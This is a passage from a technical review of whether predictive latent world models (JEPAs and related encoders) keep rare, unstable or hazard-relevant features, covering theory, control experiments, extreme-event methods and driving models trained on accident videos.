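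Adding reward labels to 2 per cent of the training steps raised accuracy to 0.77, and labelling 5 per cent raised it to 1.00. The reward-trained model also dropped the patch when it was irrelevant, whereas the model trained on reconstruction kept it every time.

Pendharkar attributes the loss to the cue's unpredictability. In a separate check with different images, a JEPA did recover the cue perfectly when it never changed. But unpredictability can't explain every result in the table. When the agent controls the patch, its action determines the patch's next state. The second JEPA in the table receives that action, so the patch was predictable, yet training still left it out. Sobal and colleagues' controlled dot was also left out despite being predictable from the action.

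### Keeping a feature for what it predicts

Pendharkar's cue is also unusual in that it doesn't affect any later image. It determines the reward, but the reward-free models never receive the reward. The traffic light that Levy and colleagues describe, by contrast, helps to predict the cyclist.

In their account, training compares whole sets of features that would take up the same amount of information in the latent. They call the set that best predicts itself the predictive closure. Let X be the current observation, Y the set's current values and Y′ its next values. The best set has the smallest value of

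H(Y′ | X) + I(X; Y′ | Y).

The first term, aleatoric uncertainty, is how uncertain the next values remain given the full current observation. The second, predictive leakage, is how much the current observation reveals about those values beyond what the set itself reveals.

For example, suppose a latent has room for two bits. A traffic light changes at random, and a cyclist rides at the next step only if the light is green now. A flickering sign also changes at random but affects nothing. Two background details, such as the colours of two buildings, never change during a video.

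| Set in the latent | Aleatoric uncertainty | Predictive leakage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist and sign | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Light and cyclist | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Cyclist and one building | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Both buildings | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the scene contains only the light, the cyclist and the sign, the encoder should keep the light and the cyclist, so it can be right to keep a random feature. But when the scene also contains the two buildings, keeping them scores better than keeping any set that includes the light. A one-bit light can provide at most one bit of information about the future, so encoding it never removes more uncertainty than it adds. The encoder is therefore sure to keep a traffic light only when the latent has capacity left after encoding the static scenery, and real streets contain a great deal of static scenery.

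The same account explains the dot experiments. The model encodes a fixed background instead of the dot, just as it encodes the buildings. If the background changes in every frame, the model drops it, as it drops the sign, and encodes the dot.

### Testing the idea with collages

Levy and colleagues tested their theory on collages of small photographs, using a latent of only three dimensions so that features would have to compete for space. In the first experiment, each frame contained two photographs and a small light. One photograph changed at every step. The light determined which one with probability q, and otherwise the choice was random. The light's next state was always random. As q rose from 0 to 1, a probe recovered the light's state more accurately, as the theory predicts. The information the light gives about which photograph will change rises steeply with q, from 0.19 bits at q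 = 0.5 to 1 bit at q = 1.

In the second experiment, the photographs formed two pairs, A with B and C with D. Within each pair, a photograph often moved to its partner's position in the next frame. When the researchers raised the probability that C would move to D's position from 0.6 to 1 and left the other pair unchanged, the latent went from representing A and B better to representing C and D better. By the same logic, adding a new and very predictable sensor to a car could cause the latent to drop a hazard, even if the hazard itself hadn't changed.

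A third experiment enlarged the group that competed with A and B from 2 photographs to 16, while keeping its photographs equally predictable on average. Probe accuracy for the group fell at every increase, and with 16 photographs the latent represented A and B better than the group. This switch was less reliable than the other results, because with a weaker SIGReg penalty it happened in only one of three runs. A warning that depends on a long chain of linked features might fail in the same way as the larger group if only part of the chain fits in the latent.

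The researchers also tried to steer the latent indirectly. When they trained it to reconstruct a coarse version of C, it also retained more about D and less about A and B. They then replaced this extra training with supplying C directly to the predictor. The latent usually retained more about D and less about B, but it also retained more about A, which the theory doesn't explain.

These experiments show the direction of each effect but not its size in a large model trained on natural video. The theory also assumes an ideal encoder and predictor, but in the traffic-light experiment with q = 1, the trained model distinguished the true next frame from an impossible one only 77 per cent of the time.

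### When the surroundings are easier to predict

*The Predictive-Causal Gap* (Liu, 2026) makes a more pessimistic claim about related features. Liu divides the world into a system the designer cares about and surroundings that influence it. Liu argues that if the surroundings are slower or less noisy than the system, an encoder trained to predict will track them instead, and a larger model won't help.

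The main example only partly supports this. Liu's encoder reduces the state to a single number, a weighted sum of one system variable and one surrounding variable, and fixes the length of the weight vector. The best weight vector is 43.7 degrees from the system's axis, so it slightly favours the system, and it lies almost exactly along the direction in which the state varies least. The latent's correlation with its own next value is only about 0.04, so the prediction error is low because the latent barely varies. Penalties against collapse are meant to prevent this. If the latent must have unit variance, the best encoder for the same example has a correlation of 0.987 and gives the surroundings nearly twice the weight of the system. The example therefore supports the claim under that constraint, although Liu's own calculation doesn't show it.

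The experiments with neural networks are weaker evidence. Over 2,695 training runs, an average of 49 per cent of the encoders' sensitivity was to the system, close to an even split. In a nonlinear test, Liu classed 55 per cent of ordinary models as dominated by the surroundings, compared with 24 per cent of models trained to predict only the system. Most of these models favoured the surroundings only slightly, and when Liu required a margin of 5 per cent, the counts fell to 1 of 51 ordinary models and 0 of 49 system-only models.

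Liu puts more weight on the results after the surroundings changed, when the ordinary models' error rose by a factor of 1.82 and the other models' error stayed the same. But Liu had doubled the noise in the surroundings, which the ordinary models also had to predict. For one-step forecasts, the added noise would raise even a perfect predictor's error by a factor of (0.3² + 0.4²)/(0.3² + 0.2²), or about 1.92. The increase is therefore weak evidence about what the models had encoded.

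### What this implies for a rare hazard

These studies vary how slow, predictable or useful a feature is, but not how rarely it occurs. The dot, the ball and the cube are always present, and the random cue and the traffic light are in each state half the time. None of the results directly shows what happens to a hazard that appears in one frame in a thousand.

A rough calculation suggests that recording a rare hazard can lower a predictive model's loss. Suppose a hazard appears at random in a small fraction ε of frames and lasts one frame. If the encoder records it by moving the latent a distance d, the model can't predict the move, which adds about εd² to the average squared error. Suppose the hazard also has a visible consequence, such as the car ahead swerving, which moves the next latent a distance D. A model that hasn't recorded the hazard can't predict the swerve, which adds about εD².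 Recording the hazard therefore lowers the loss if D is larger than d, however rare the hazard is.

Rarity does weaken the incentive to record a hazard. With d = 1 and D = 2, recording a hazard with ε = 0.001 lowers the loss by about 0.003. Recording an event that occurs in half of all frames would lower it by 0.75, or 250 times as much. A model could easily drop a rare hazard to predict something common slightly better.

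If the hazard has no visible consequence, D is 0 and dropping the hazard lowers the loss. This is the rare version of Pendharkar's cue, such as a child who runs across the road and is gone before anyone reacts. The pressure to drop the child is just as weak, at about 0.001, so a trace might survive from the untrained encoder, though no experiment here tests that.

Recordings of careful drivers create a further difficulty. A driver who sees the child brakes, so the child visibly affects what happens next. But an action-conditioned model also receives the braking as an input. It can already predict from the braking that the car will slow down, so encoding the child in the latent improves its predictions less. Levy and colleagues' theory also implies this, although they haven't yet tested it with real actions.

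Reward labels would also be less efficient for a rare hazard than they were in Pendharkar's study. Labelling 2 per cent of its 20,000 training steps gives 400 labels, about 200 for each state of the patch. If a hazard appears in one step in a thousand, 400 randomly chosen labels would contain 0.4 examples on average, and collecting 200 examples would take about 200,000 labels.

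## Can a model predict well and still lose the directions that lead to failure?

A balancing robot can fall if it fails to correct a slight lean. Control engineers call such a lean an unstable mode, a direction of the state in which a small disturbance grows unless control corrects it. In October 2026, Toso, LeCun, Anderson and Bounou proved in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that a world model can reach the lowest possible training loss with every unstable mode missing from its latent.

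### What a controller has to see

The proof concerns linear systems, in which the next state x′ depends on the present state x and the action a through two fixed matrices:

x′ = Ax + Ba.

If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ, and the agent does nothing, a disturbance along v is λ times as large one step later. It fades if |λ| is below 1 and grows if |λ| is above 1. (A is not the transition matrix of the earlier sections, which never has an eigenvalue above 1.)

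One example is a pole balanced on a moving cart, with time steps of 0.02 seconds. Its unstable mode has an eigenvalue of about 1.10, so an uncorrected lean doubles roughly every 0.15 seconds.

Let the latent be z = Fx, where F combines the camera and the encoder, and suppose that Fv = 0 for an eigenvector v with |λ| ≥ 1. Two starting states that differ by v have the same latent, so a controller that uses only the latent applies the same action to both. One step later the states differ by λv. Their latents still match because F(λv) = λFv = 0, so the controller applies the same action to both again. The gap between the states never shrinks, so the controller cannot bring both to rest.

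Toso and colleagues also prove the converse. If every mode with |λ| ≥ 1 affects the sequence of latents, and the agent's actions can correct every such mode, then some controller can stabilise the system from the latents alone. Engineers call the condition on the latents detectability. An encoder can meet this condition and still drop any mode that decays on its own.

### A perfect loss without the unstable modes

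Neither prediction loss nor SIGReg guarantees detectability. To prove this, Toso and colleagues split the state into an unstable part x_u and a stable part x_s, and choose coordinates in which A has four blocks: A_u and Δ in the top row, 0 and A_s in the bottom row. Written out, the two rows are

x_u′ = A_u x_u + Δx_s + B_u a

x_s′ = A_s x_s + B_s a.

Because of the zero block, the unstable part has no effect on the stable part. Now take an encoder that ignores x_u and outputs z = F_s x_s, where F_s is an invertible matrix. The next latent is

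z′ = F_s A_s F_s⁻¹ z + F_s B_s a,

which a linear predictor can calculate from z and a without any error. If x_s has a Gaussian distribution in the training data, F_s can also rescale it so that z is exactly standard Gaussian, which minimises SIGReg. Both parts of the loss are then as low as they can be, yet x_u could grow without limit and z would not change.

This proves that such encoders exist, but not that training is biased toward them. In a linear system without noise, an encoder that kept only the unstable mode could also predict perfectly, so prediction error alone can't distinguish the two.

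Toso and colleagues built a system with one unstable mode (eigenvalue 1.25) and one stable mode (eigenvalue 0.85), then used prediction loss and SIGReg to train a model whose latent was a single number. The model learned a direction far from the unstable mode, and a controller based on that direction failed to stabilise the system.

A likely cause of this loss is the unstable mode's low variance in the training data. The starting states spread 30 times as far along the stable mode as along the unstable one, which imitates recordings of a machine that its operators kept close to balance. An encoder that begins with equal weights on the two modes therefore gets nearly all its variance from the stable one, and training can then reduce the prediction error by removing the unstable mode's small contribution. A preference for dominant eigenvectors cannot explain the loss, because the unstable mode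 has the largest eigenvalue.

Good control can also push an unstable mode down the spectral rankings described in earlier sections. Suppose a disturbance of size x would grow to 1.25x in one step, but the controller always subtracts x, leaving 0.25x. The mode then has an eigenvalue of 0.25 in the transition matrix for that policy, even though it would grow fastest if the controller stopped. A method that ranks patterns by this matrix would drop the mode early, and a better controller would make it drop the mode even earlier.

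### Reconstructing the actions

The proposed remedy is to train the latents so that an extra network can reconstruct all the actions in a short window from the window's first and last latents. Toso and colleagues call this endpoint inverse dynamics because it works backwards from results to actions.

A linear system that starts at x reaches A^H x + Ru after H steps, where u lists the H actions and R is the matrix [A^(H−1)B … AB B]. From a given starting state, the actions affect the last latent only through FRu, where F is the encoder. If the network reconstructs every action sequence exactly, different sequences must give different values of FRu. The encoder must therefore preserve every direction in which H actions can move the state. For a large enough H, these directions include every unstable mode that the agent can correct.

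The theorem requires the data to cover a continuous range of action sequences from almost every starting state. Recordings of an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation would not meet this condition.

Longer windows make unstable modes easier to recover. Ten steps after an action, its effect along a mode with eigenvalue 1.25 has grown to 9.3 times its initial size, while its effect along a mode with eigenvalue 0.85 has shrunk to a fifth. Toso and colleagues prove, under some further assumptions, that the directions in which actions have the largest total effect converge to the unstable modes as the window length H grows.

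In practice, they add the reconstruction error to the training loss without expecting it to reach zero. Their pole-balancing experiments also don't quite meet the theorem's conditions. With four state variables and one action, a linear version of the cart and pole needs a window of four steps for the reachable directions to include the unstable mode, but the experiments used three.

A more important limit for safety is that the guarantee covers only directions that the agent's actions can change, which excludes a boulder that falls whatever the driver does. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) shows what can happen to such objects. Its model is trained to infer each action from two successive latents. This loss replaces SIGReg in preventing collapse, because collapsed latents would contain no information about the action.

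In one experiment, the agent controlled one dot while another moved at random. The latent had only two significant dimensions, enough for the controlled dot's position, and contained almost no information about the random dot. In another experiment, a triangle rotated at random and the agent could not control it. A decoder trained to draw the triangle from the latent produced a blur averaged over all orientations.

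An encoder trained this way could ignore a randomly moving obstacle for nearly the same reason. The obstacle's position would help the encoder infer the action only around a collision, when the obstacle changed the action's effect.

Objects that the agent can move only by touching them are an intermediate case. On PushT, a block-pushing task, a linear probe explained 66 per cent of the variance in the block's orientation with inverse dynamics and 93 per cent with SIGReg. With a nonlinear probe, the figures were 88 and 99 per cent. Planning with inverse dynamics was no worse overall. The two methods performed about equally on three two-dimensional tasks, and on a three-dimensional task with a robot arm and a cube, inverse dynamics succeeded in 84 per cent of trials and SIGReg in 59 per cent.

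Ivashkov and colleagues consider this filtering desirable but acknowledge that it may remove information a later task needs. They also warn that the encoder may keep things the agent cannot control if those things are correlated with its actions in the data. This could help the encoder keep hazards. If recorded drivers brake whenever a child appears, the child's presence helps to identify the braking, unless the change in the car's speed is already enough to identify it.

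### Balancing a pole and walking

Toso and colleagues also trained neural networks on CartPole, a simulated version of the cart and pole. The encoder received camera images and the four physical variables, so its input contained everything a controller needs. They tested three ways of using each model to choose actions. Linear control approximates the predictor with a linear system around the upright position and calculates a fixed feedback rule from that system. The other two methods search for a good sequence of actions, one by sampling many sequences and the other by following gradients.

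| Training | Linear control | Time near upright under linear control | Sampling search | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction, SIGReg | 0% | 20% | 100% | 90% |
| Multi-step prediction, SIGReg | 0% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| One-step prediction, action reconstruction | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-step prediction, SIGReg and action reconstruction | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |

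All the figures except the time near upright are success rates over ten trials. The difference under linear control is very large, but the listed settings include only one training seed. The last row suggests that SIGReg does no harm here when the model must also reconstruct actions.

The search results count against the strongest reading of the theory, that the SIGReg latents lose the unstable mode completely. If the latents had lost it, search should probably have failed too, given the argument about two starting states, but it balanced the pole in 90 to 100 per cent of trials. Toso and colleagues conclude that these models kept enough information for repeated planning, but that their local linear approximations were too poor for a linear controller. CartPole is therefore evidence that prediction and SIGReg can distort an unstable mode, but not that they erase it.

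Search also needs far more computation. The sampling planner evaluated 3,000 sequences of ten actions for each action it took, whereas linear control only multiplies the latent by a fixed matrix. Search did not always make SIGReg work, either. When the encoder received only the four physical variables instead of images, the sampling planner succeeded in 20 per cent of trials with one type of predictor and none with another. With action reconstruction, it succeeded in every trial with both predictors.

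Action reconstruction also failed in some tests. When the researchers used frozen image features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, no training method produced a working linear controller. With the same features, the sampling planner succeeded in 100 per cent of trials with SIGReg and in at most 40 per cent with action reconstruction. Near the upright position, DINOv2's features changed 22 to 26 times as much as the physical state, which may have made the motion hard to model. Features from iBOT, another vision model, changed about as much as the state, and with these features, action reconstruction combined with multi-step prediction succeeded in 100 per cent of trials under linear control.

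The second main test was Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot that needs constant correction to keep walking. Every planner began its search from the actions of a policy that could already walk. The table shows averages over ten trials.

| Model used for planning | Speed | Distance | Final torso height |
|---|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | 3.61 m/s | 14.43 m | 1.21 m |
| One-step prediction, SIGReg | 0.08 m/s | 0.06 m | 0.98 m |
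| Multi-step prediction, SIGReg | 0.46 m/s | 0.66 m | 0.85 m |
| One-step prediction, action reconstruction | 2.91 m/s | 9.15 m | 0.92 m |

Action reconstruction brought the robot much closer to the speed it achieved with the true dynamics, but its torso ended almost as low as with the SIGReg models, which suggests that it still fell. Dividing distance by speed gives a rough average trial duration of 4.0 seconds with the true dynamics, 3.1 with action reconstruction, and 0.8 and 1.4 with the SIGReg models. If trials ended when the robot fell, as they normally do in this simulator, action reconstruction delayed falls considerably but did not prevent them.

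### Small directions that trigger large events

Researchers who study turbulence, ocean waves and weather face a similar problem. Their standard compression method is principal component analysis, which fluid dynamicists call proper orthogonal decomposition. It keeps the directions along which the state varies most, and in a fluid these usually contain the most energy. The beginnings of an extreme event often contain very little energy, so the method can discard them.

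Wan, Vlachas and colleagues (2018), in *Data-assisted reduced-order modeling of extreme events in complex dynamical systems*, studied a six-variable model of the atmosphere that switches irregularly between two patterns of flow. Five directions accounted for 99.6 per cent of its variance. But when they restricted the equations to those five, the simulated atmosphere settled into a single unchanging state. The reduced model's short-term forecasts were still fairly accurate, so testing only those forecasts could have missed the problem.

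A direction with little variance can matter this much because it affects the directions with more variance, for instance by passing energy between them. This influence also makes it possible to recover the missing direction's effect. Wan and colleagues added a recurrent neural network that inferred the effect from the recent history of the other five directions, and the irregular behaviour returned. This repair would not work in the block-matrix construction, where the unstable part does not affect the stable part, so the stable part's history contains no information about it.

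### Weighing a direction by its effect on the outcome

Ranking directions by variance does not account for which outcomes matter. *Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections* (Zolman, Mokbel and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that does, called CoBRAS. The designer first chooses a quantity that signals an extreme event, such as the energy of a wave. For many sampled states, CoBRAS then calculates the gradient of that quantity's future values with respect to the present state. The gradient measures how much a small push in each direction would change the outcome. With the states as the columns of a matrix X and the gradients as the columns of Y, CoBRAS keeps the leading singular vectors of YᵀX.

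When directions vary independently and have independent effects, CoBRAS effectively ranks each one by its typical size multiplied by the outcome's sensitivity to it. Suppose one direction has a typical size of 10 and a sensitivity of 0.01, while another has a size of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 50. The first has 10,000 times as much variance, but CoBRAS ranks the second higher because its product is 5, compared with 0.1 for the first.

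Zolman and colleagues compared the two rankings on Kolmogorov flow, a simulated turbulent fluid with occasional bursts in its rate of energy loss. Each state consists of 65,536 numbers. They trained classifiers to predict whether a burst was coming from a few of each ranking's leading directions, or modes. At least eight variance-ranked modes were needed to match the performance of two CoBRAS modes. The classifier with two CoBRAS modes also caught more bursts than one given the whole state, presumably because it had fewer irrelevant inputs.

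The classifier caught only about half of the bursts at lead times of 16 time units or more, and the gap between the two rankings narrowed in more turbulent flows.

Two other systems gave similar results. In a network of 101 simulated neurons that occasionally all fire together, a classifier using two CoBRAS modes correctly classified 87 per cent of the states that led to an event within 50 time units, and 96 per cent of those that did not. For rogue waves in a simulated ocean, the figures were 92.7 and 97.7 per cent. These rates would still produce many false alarms for a very rare event. If one state in 100 leads to an event, the neuron classifier would raise between four and five false alarms for each correct one.

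Zolman and colleagues used the modes for control to test whether they cause the events or merely accompany them. In Kolmogorov flow, small pushes along two modes prevented every burst in a run that would otherwise have had several. In the ocean simulation, a controller that acted on at most 3 per cent of the water's surface at a time prevented extreme waves. These are individual demonstrations, so they don't show how often such control would fail.

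To use CoBRAS, someone must specify the dangerous outcome and supply a model for calculating gradients. The model can be learned. For Kolmogorov flow, a neural network trained on recorded states gave almost the same first two modes as the true equations. But that network predicted the entire state of the fluid. If a latent world model had already dropped a hazard, its predictions would not respond to the hazard, so its gradients could not reveal the omission.

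A fixed set of modes may also be unsuitable when the dangerous direction keeps changing. Katsidoniotaki and Sapsis (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Deep Learning for Predicting Extreme Events*, argue that extreme events often grow along a few directions that are unstable only briefly. They say that standard spectral methods, including Koopman modes, have difficulty capturing these directions. Koopman modes are the counterpart of transition-matrix eigenvectors for systems without randomness.

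Their method follows a small set of directions that turn as the fluid moves, to stay aligned with the disturbances growing fastest at that moment. If a disturbance grows by a factor g over a time T, its growth rate, called a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, is (ln g)/T. In Kolmogorov flow, the largest growth rate peaked before bursts. Six moving directions captured this rate well, but two underestimated it.

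Katsidoniotaki and Sapsis then trained a network to forecast energy loss from the growth rate and compared it with a forecast based on the strength of one large-scale wave in the fluid. The growth rate gave better warnings at every lead time they tested, from 2 to 15 time units, although both forecasts were much worse at 15. The wave was a demanding comparison because the first two CoBRAS modes closely resemble it. Tracking the current instability therefore provided information that a good fixed feature lacked. However, the method learned from 210,000 snapshots of a simulation that bursts repeatedly, and nobody could safely collect comparable failure data from real cars.

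## What changes when hazards are scarce in the training data?

Scarcity is a separate problem from truncation, which drops patterns that are in the data. An encoder can't learn a hazard that is missing from its training data, however many latent dimensions it has.

Suppose a hazard takes up one frame in 10,000. A million frames, or about 28 hours of driving at ten frames a second, should then include about 100 hazard frames. If each hazard lasts one frame, that gives about 100 separate examples, enough to estimate a crash probability near 50 per cent to within about 10 percentage points. If each lasts 50 frames, the 100 frames come from only about two events.

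A longer recording solves that problem, but it doesn't help with a hazard that drivers always avert. When a ball rolls into the road, a careful driver brakes, so the data contain the ball, the braking and a safe outcome, but not what happens when the car doesn't brake.

### Missing hazards and poorly encoded hazards

A hazard that is missing from the data contributes nothing to the training loss. Two encoders that agree on every recorded frame have the same loss, even if only one would give the hazard a distinct latent. How the network generalises determines which one training produces. A hazard that is present but poorly encoded does affect the loss, but using the latent dimensions for other features reduces the loss more. A larger latent or a different objective can help with poor encoding, but a missing hazard requires new data or knowledge from another source.

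*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world-model safety, lists incomplete data among the causes of failure that don't require an attacker. It separately warns that a compact latent may compress hazard information or merge it with something else. Recalibrating the model's probabilities afterwards fixes neither problem. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that better calibration can't recover a hazard the model has no way to represent.

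Gaps in the data are especially harmful when a planner uses the model. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFER* that a planner picks the action with the highest predicted value, so it tends to pick actions that the model overrates. Their planner compares 135 candidate action sequences. If all 135 were equally good and the model's errors were independent and normally distributed, the model would overrate the chosen sequence by an average of about 2.6 standard deviations of its error. The errors are largest for actions that careful drivers never take, such as braking much later than usual.

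### Rare classes in contrastive learning

Much of the experimental evidence on scarcity comes from contrastive learning. This method makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping and recolouring it, and trains an encoder to give the copies similar latents while keeping the latents of different images apart. Cui and colleagues' JEPA loss, which keeps the largest singular values, has the same two aims. The contrastive losses in the experiments below have a different formula, so the spectral theory describes them only approximately.

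In *An Investigation of Representation and Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2023) removed 99 per cent of one class from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. This left 50 images of that class, about 0.1 per cent of the remaining data. They measured the average distance between that class's latents and those of every other class, and compared these distances with those in a model trained on the full dataset.

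The rare class moved towards the class it most resembled. The distance between automobiles and trucks fell by 22 per cent when automobiles were rare and by 17 per cent when trucks were rare. For deer and horses, and for airplanes and ships, it fell by 5 to 15 per cent. The classes did not merge, but the shift explained part of the drop in accuracy of a classifier trained on the latents. If hazards behave the same way, the latent for a child in the road might move towards the latent for a child on the pavement, even though the two call for different responses from the driver.

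Maity and colleagues also ran a simulation without images or a neural network. It has three groups of points, with links between the first two groups but none to the third, and each point takes the latent that minimises the contrastive loss. They shrank the first group from 64 points to 16 and then to 4, keeping the probability of each link fixed. The cosine similarity between the first two groups' latents rose from 0.52 to 0.70 and then to 0.83.

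Shrinking the group makes it less persistent as well as rarer, and the lower persistence could explain the result. The loss treats links as the steps of a random walk. Suppose, for illustration, that a point links to each member of its own group with probability 0.8 and to each of 64 points in the second group with probability 0.2. A walk in the first group then stays there at the next step with a probability of about 0.8 when the group has 64 points, 0.5 when it has 16 and 0.2 when it has 4. Rarity doesn't reduce persistence in the photographs, because two altered copies of a car are both cars, however few cars the dataset contains.

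*Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning Under Imbalanced Data* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how a feature's rarity affects learning over the course of training. It assumes that each input mixes a few of many possible features and that the network is a simplified transformer with one attention layer. Early in training, the weight on a feature grows at a rate that depends on how common the feature is, while weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrinks all weights by the same proportion. After training converges, rarer features still have smaller weights, and fewer neurons respond to a rare feature alone.

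Littwin and colleagues' analysis of linear JEPAs was more favourable to rare features, because a feature's rarity hardly affected its final weight. The two analyses assume different losses, networks and data, so it is unclear which better describes a practical world model.

Liao and colleagues also study a remedy called pruning. At each training epoch, it temporarily switches off the neurons with the smallest weights, which tend to encode rare features. The loss then rises on examples with those features, so those examples have more influence on the next update. The table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the latents. The imbalance is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, and the gap is the difference in accuracy between the most common fifth of classes and the rarest fifth.

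| Dataset | Imbalance | Accuracy | With pruning | Gap | With pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 90.9% | 91.5% | 1.5 points | 1.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 74.2% | 81.3% | 5.7 points | 5.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 47.1% | 54.9% | 7.1 points | 4.4 points |
| ImageNet | 256 | 63.2% | 65.1% | 8.5 points | 7.2 points |

Pruning improved accuracy every time, but on the imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 it barely narrowed the gap between common and rare classes, so common classes must have gained about as much as rare ones. Researchers usually create these imbalanced versions by deleting images, so part of the fall from 90.9 to 74.2 per cent is probably due to having less data. Pruning also can't help with a missing hazard, because it works by increasing the influence of examples already in the training data.

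### Features learned from common data

A model can learn some of what it needs to know about a rare state from examples of other states. In *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2022) trained encoders on balanced and imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with the same total number of images. Imbalance reduced accuracy less for encoders trained without labels than for those trained to predict labels, at every dataset size and degree of imbalance they tried.

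Liu and colleagues' explanation is that an encoder trained without labels learns more from the common classes than one trained with labels. Suppose two common classes differ in one feature, while a second feature varies within both classes and is unrelated to their labels. A rare third class is recognisable only by the second feature. An encoder trained on labels doesn't need that feature to separate the common classes, and the rare class has too few examples for the encoder to learn it from them. An encoder trained without labels learns both features because both account for much of the variation in the images. Liu and colleagues prove this for a simple linear model.

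They also tested the explanation on images made of two halves. In five common classes, with 5,000 images each, the left half determined the label and the right half came from a random photograph. In five rare classes, with ten images each, the left half was blank and the right half determined the label. A linear classifier then used the frozen latents to distinguish the rare classes. Its accuracy was 70.1 per cent with the encoder trained without labels and 44.3 per cent with the one trained on labels. With an encoder trained only on the 50 rare images, it was 36.5 per cent, about the same as with an untrained network.

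This result is encouraging for hazards made of familiar parts. A driving dataset may contain no children running into the road but thousands of people walking on pavements, so an encoder could learn what a person looks like and how people move. However, the classifier in this test learned from 25,000 labelled images of the rare classes, far more than anyone is likely to have for a real hazard. An encoder can also drop a useful feature even when it is common. Sobal and colleagues' moving dot appeared in every frame, yet their JEPA encoded a fixed background instead.

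Later work supports a modest version of the claim. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) found that CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, is relatively robust to very uneven web data. The study attributes this partly to the captions and the scale of the data, and reports that some of the lessons transfer to training without labels. A robot's camera recordings don't come with captions, though. *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset* (2025) reports that standard contrastive learning still performs poorly on imbalanced versions of CIFAR. Maity and colleagues' results are compatible with Liu and colleagues', because imbalance can harm training without labels, even if it harms training with labels more.

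### Driving models that predict safe endings

A model can know what cars and children look like without knowing what happens when they collide. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests this with Vista and GEM, two models that generate video of the road ahead. Common driving datasets consist almost entirely of trips without collisions, partly because the people recording them prevent most collisions in time. Models trained on this data therefore learn about dangerous situations almost entirely from ones that ended safely.

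The researchers chose 100 dashcam recordings of real accidents. They gave each model one frame from shortly before the collision and the path the camera car then took, and the model had to predict how everyone else would move. When the frame came from half a second before impact, Vista's video included a collision in 9 scenes and GEM's in 12.

The other videos showed no collision. In nearly two thirds of the scenes for both models, the camera car slowed down or left its given path, the other vehicle kept pace with it so that the gap never closed, or the scene froze. In some of the rest, the other road user swerved, changed speed or faded from view. A model that draws a van and then makes it keep pace has evidently encoded the van, so many of these errors are in predicting the outcome rather than in representing the object. Vista and GEM generate video and are not trained by self-prediction,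 so their errors are also not direct evidence of spectral truncation.

To correct the bias, the researchers trained a "neutral" world model on 7,700 clips of routine driving and 7,939 clips from a collection of accident videos. About 40 per cent of the clips showed a crash. They also gave extra weight in the loss to the parts of the image showing road users, which are often small.

| Model | Predicted a real collision 0.5 s ahead | Predicted a false collision | Chose to brake for a dummy |
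|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% | 30% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | not tested |
| Neutral world model | 86% | 8% | 100% |

The false collision rates are based on 50 routine clips from the accident collection, so 8 per cent is four clips and 2 per cent is one. On 100 clips from a routine driving dataset, no model's rate exceeded 1 per cent. The low rates suggest that the neutral model responds to the situation in the frame rather than treating all footage from the accident collection as dangerous.

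The last column comes from six trials in which a van approached a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. The researchers used each model to choose between driving on and braking. The neutral model always chose braking once the dummy had begun to cross, although it had not trained on footage from the van. Before the crossing, it chose braking unnecessarily in 3 of 30 decisions, each time just before the dummy moved. Vista never did. The neutral model was also better at choosing between two proposed routes in 200 difficult scenes from a driving benchmark, averaging 0.78 against Vista's 0.64. Always choosing the better route would have scored 0.96.

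These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the accident videos, because the neutral model also used a different loss and had trained on other footage from the same accident collection. A cleaner test would train the same model with and without the accident videos. The model is far too slow to use in a moving car, because it takes 23 seconds to generate a 25-frame video.

### Giving rare hazards more weight

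When a dataset contains a few examples of a hazard, the simplest remedy is to increase their influence on training. Oversampling repeats them, and importance weighting multiplies their contribution to the loss. The two have the same effect on average. Both usually require someone to identify the hazard frames first, which Liao and colleagues note is difficult when the data have no labels.

Repeating 100 examples 100 times gives the model 10,000 training examples but no new information. The model can memorise the road, weather and car in each original example. Liu and colleagues measured this kind of overfitting without oversampling, on a dataset with 5,000 images in each common class and 50 in each rare class. The loss on new images exceeded the training loss by 0.035 for common classes and 0.081 for rare ones. They also cite earlier findings that, without regularisation, importance weighting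 doesn't change the classifier that a network eventually learns. But if an encoder has too few dimensions to keep every feature, the weights can change which ones it keeps.

Liu and colleagues' own method regularises rare examples more strongly instead of giving them more weight in the loss. The regularisation favours network parameters at which the loss stays low even if the parameters change slightly. On the dataset just described, the method raised accuracy from 84.3 to 85.6 per cent, close to the 85.8 per cent from balanced data. It needs no labels, because it treats an example as rare if few other latents lie near its own. This is circular for a hazard, because if the encoder has already merged the pit with the room around it, the method treats the pit as common and gives it no extra regularisation.

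Extra weight also distorts the model's probabilities. On the cliff road in an earlier example, a boulder lands in 1 per cent of frames. If training counts each of those frames 100 times, the model will learn a probability of about 50 per cent. Ma and colleagues therefore say that oversampling rare events requires recalibration. Here, dividing the predicted odds by 100 restores the correct probability, but it doesn't make the boulder any easier to predict.

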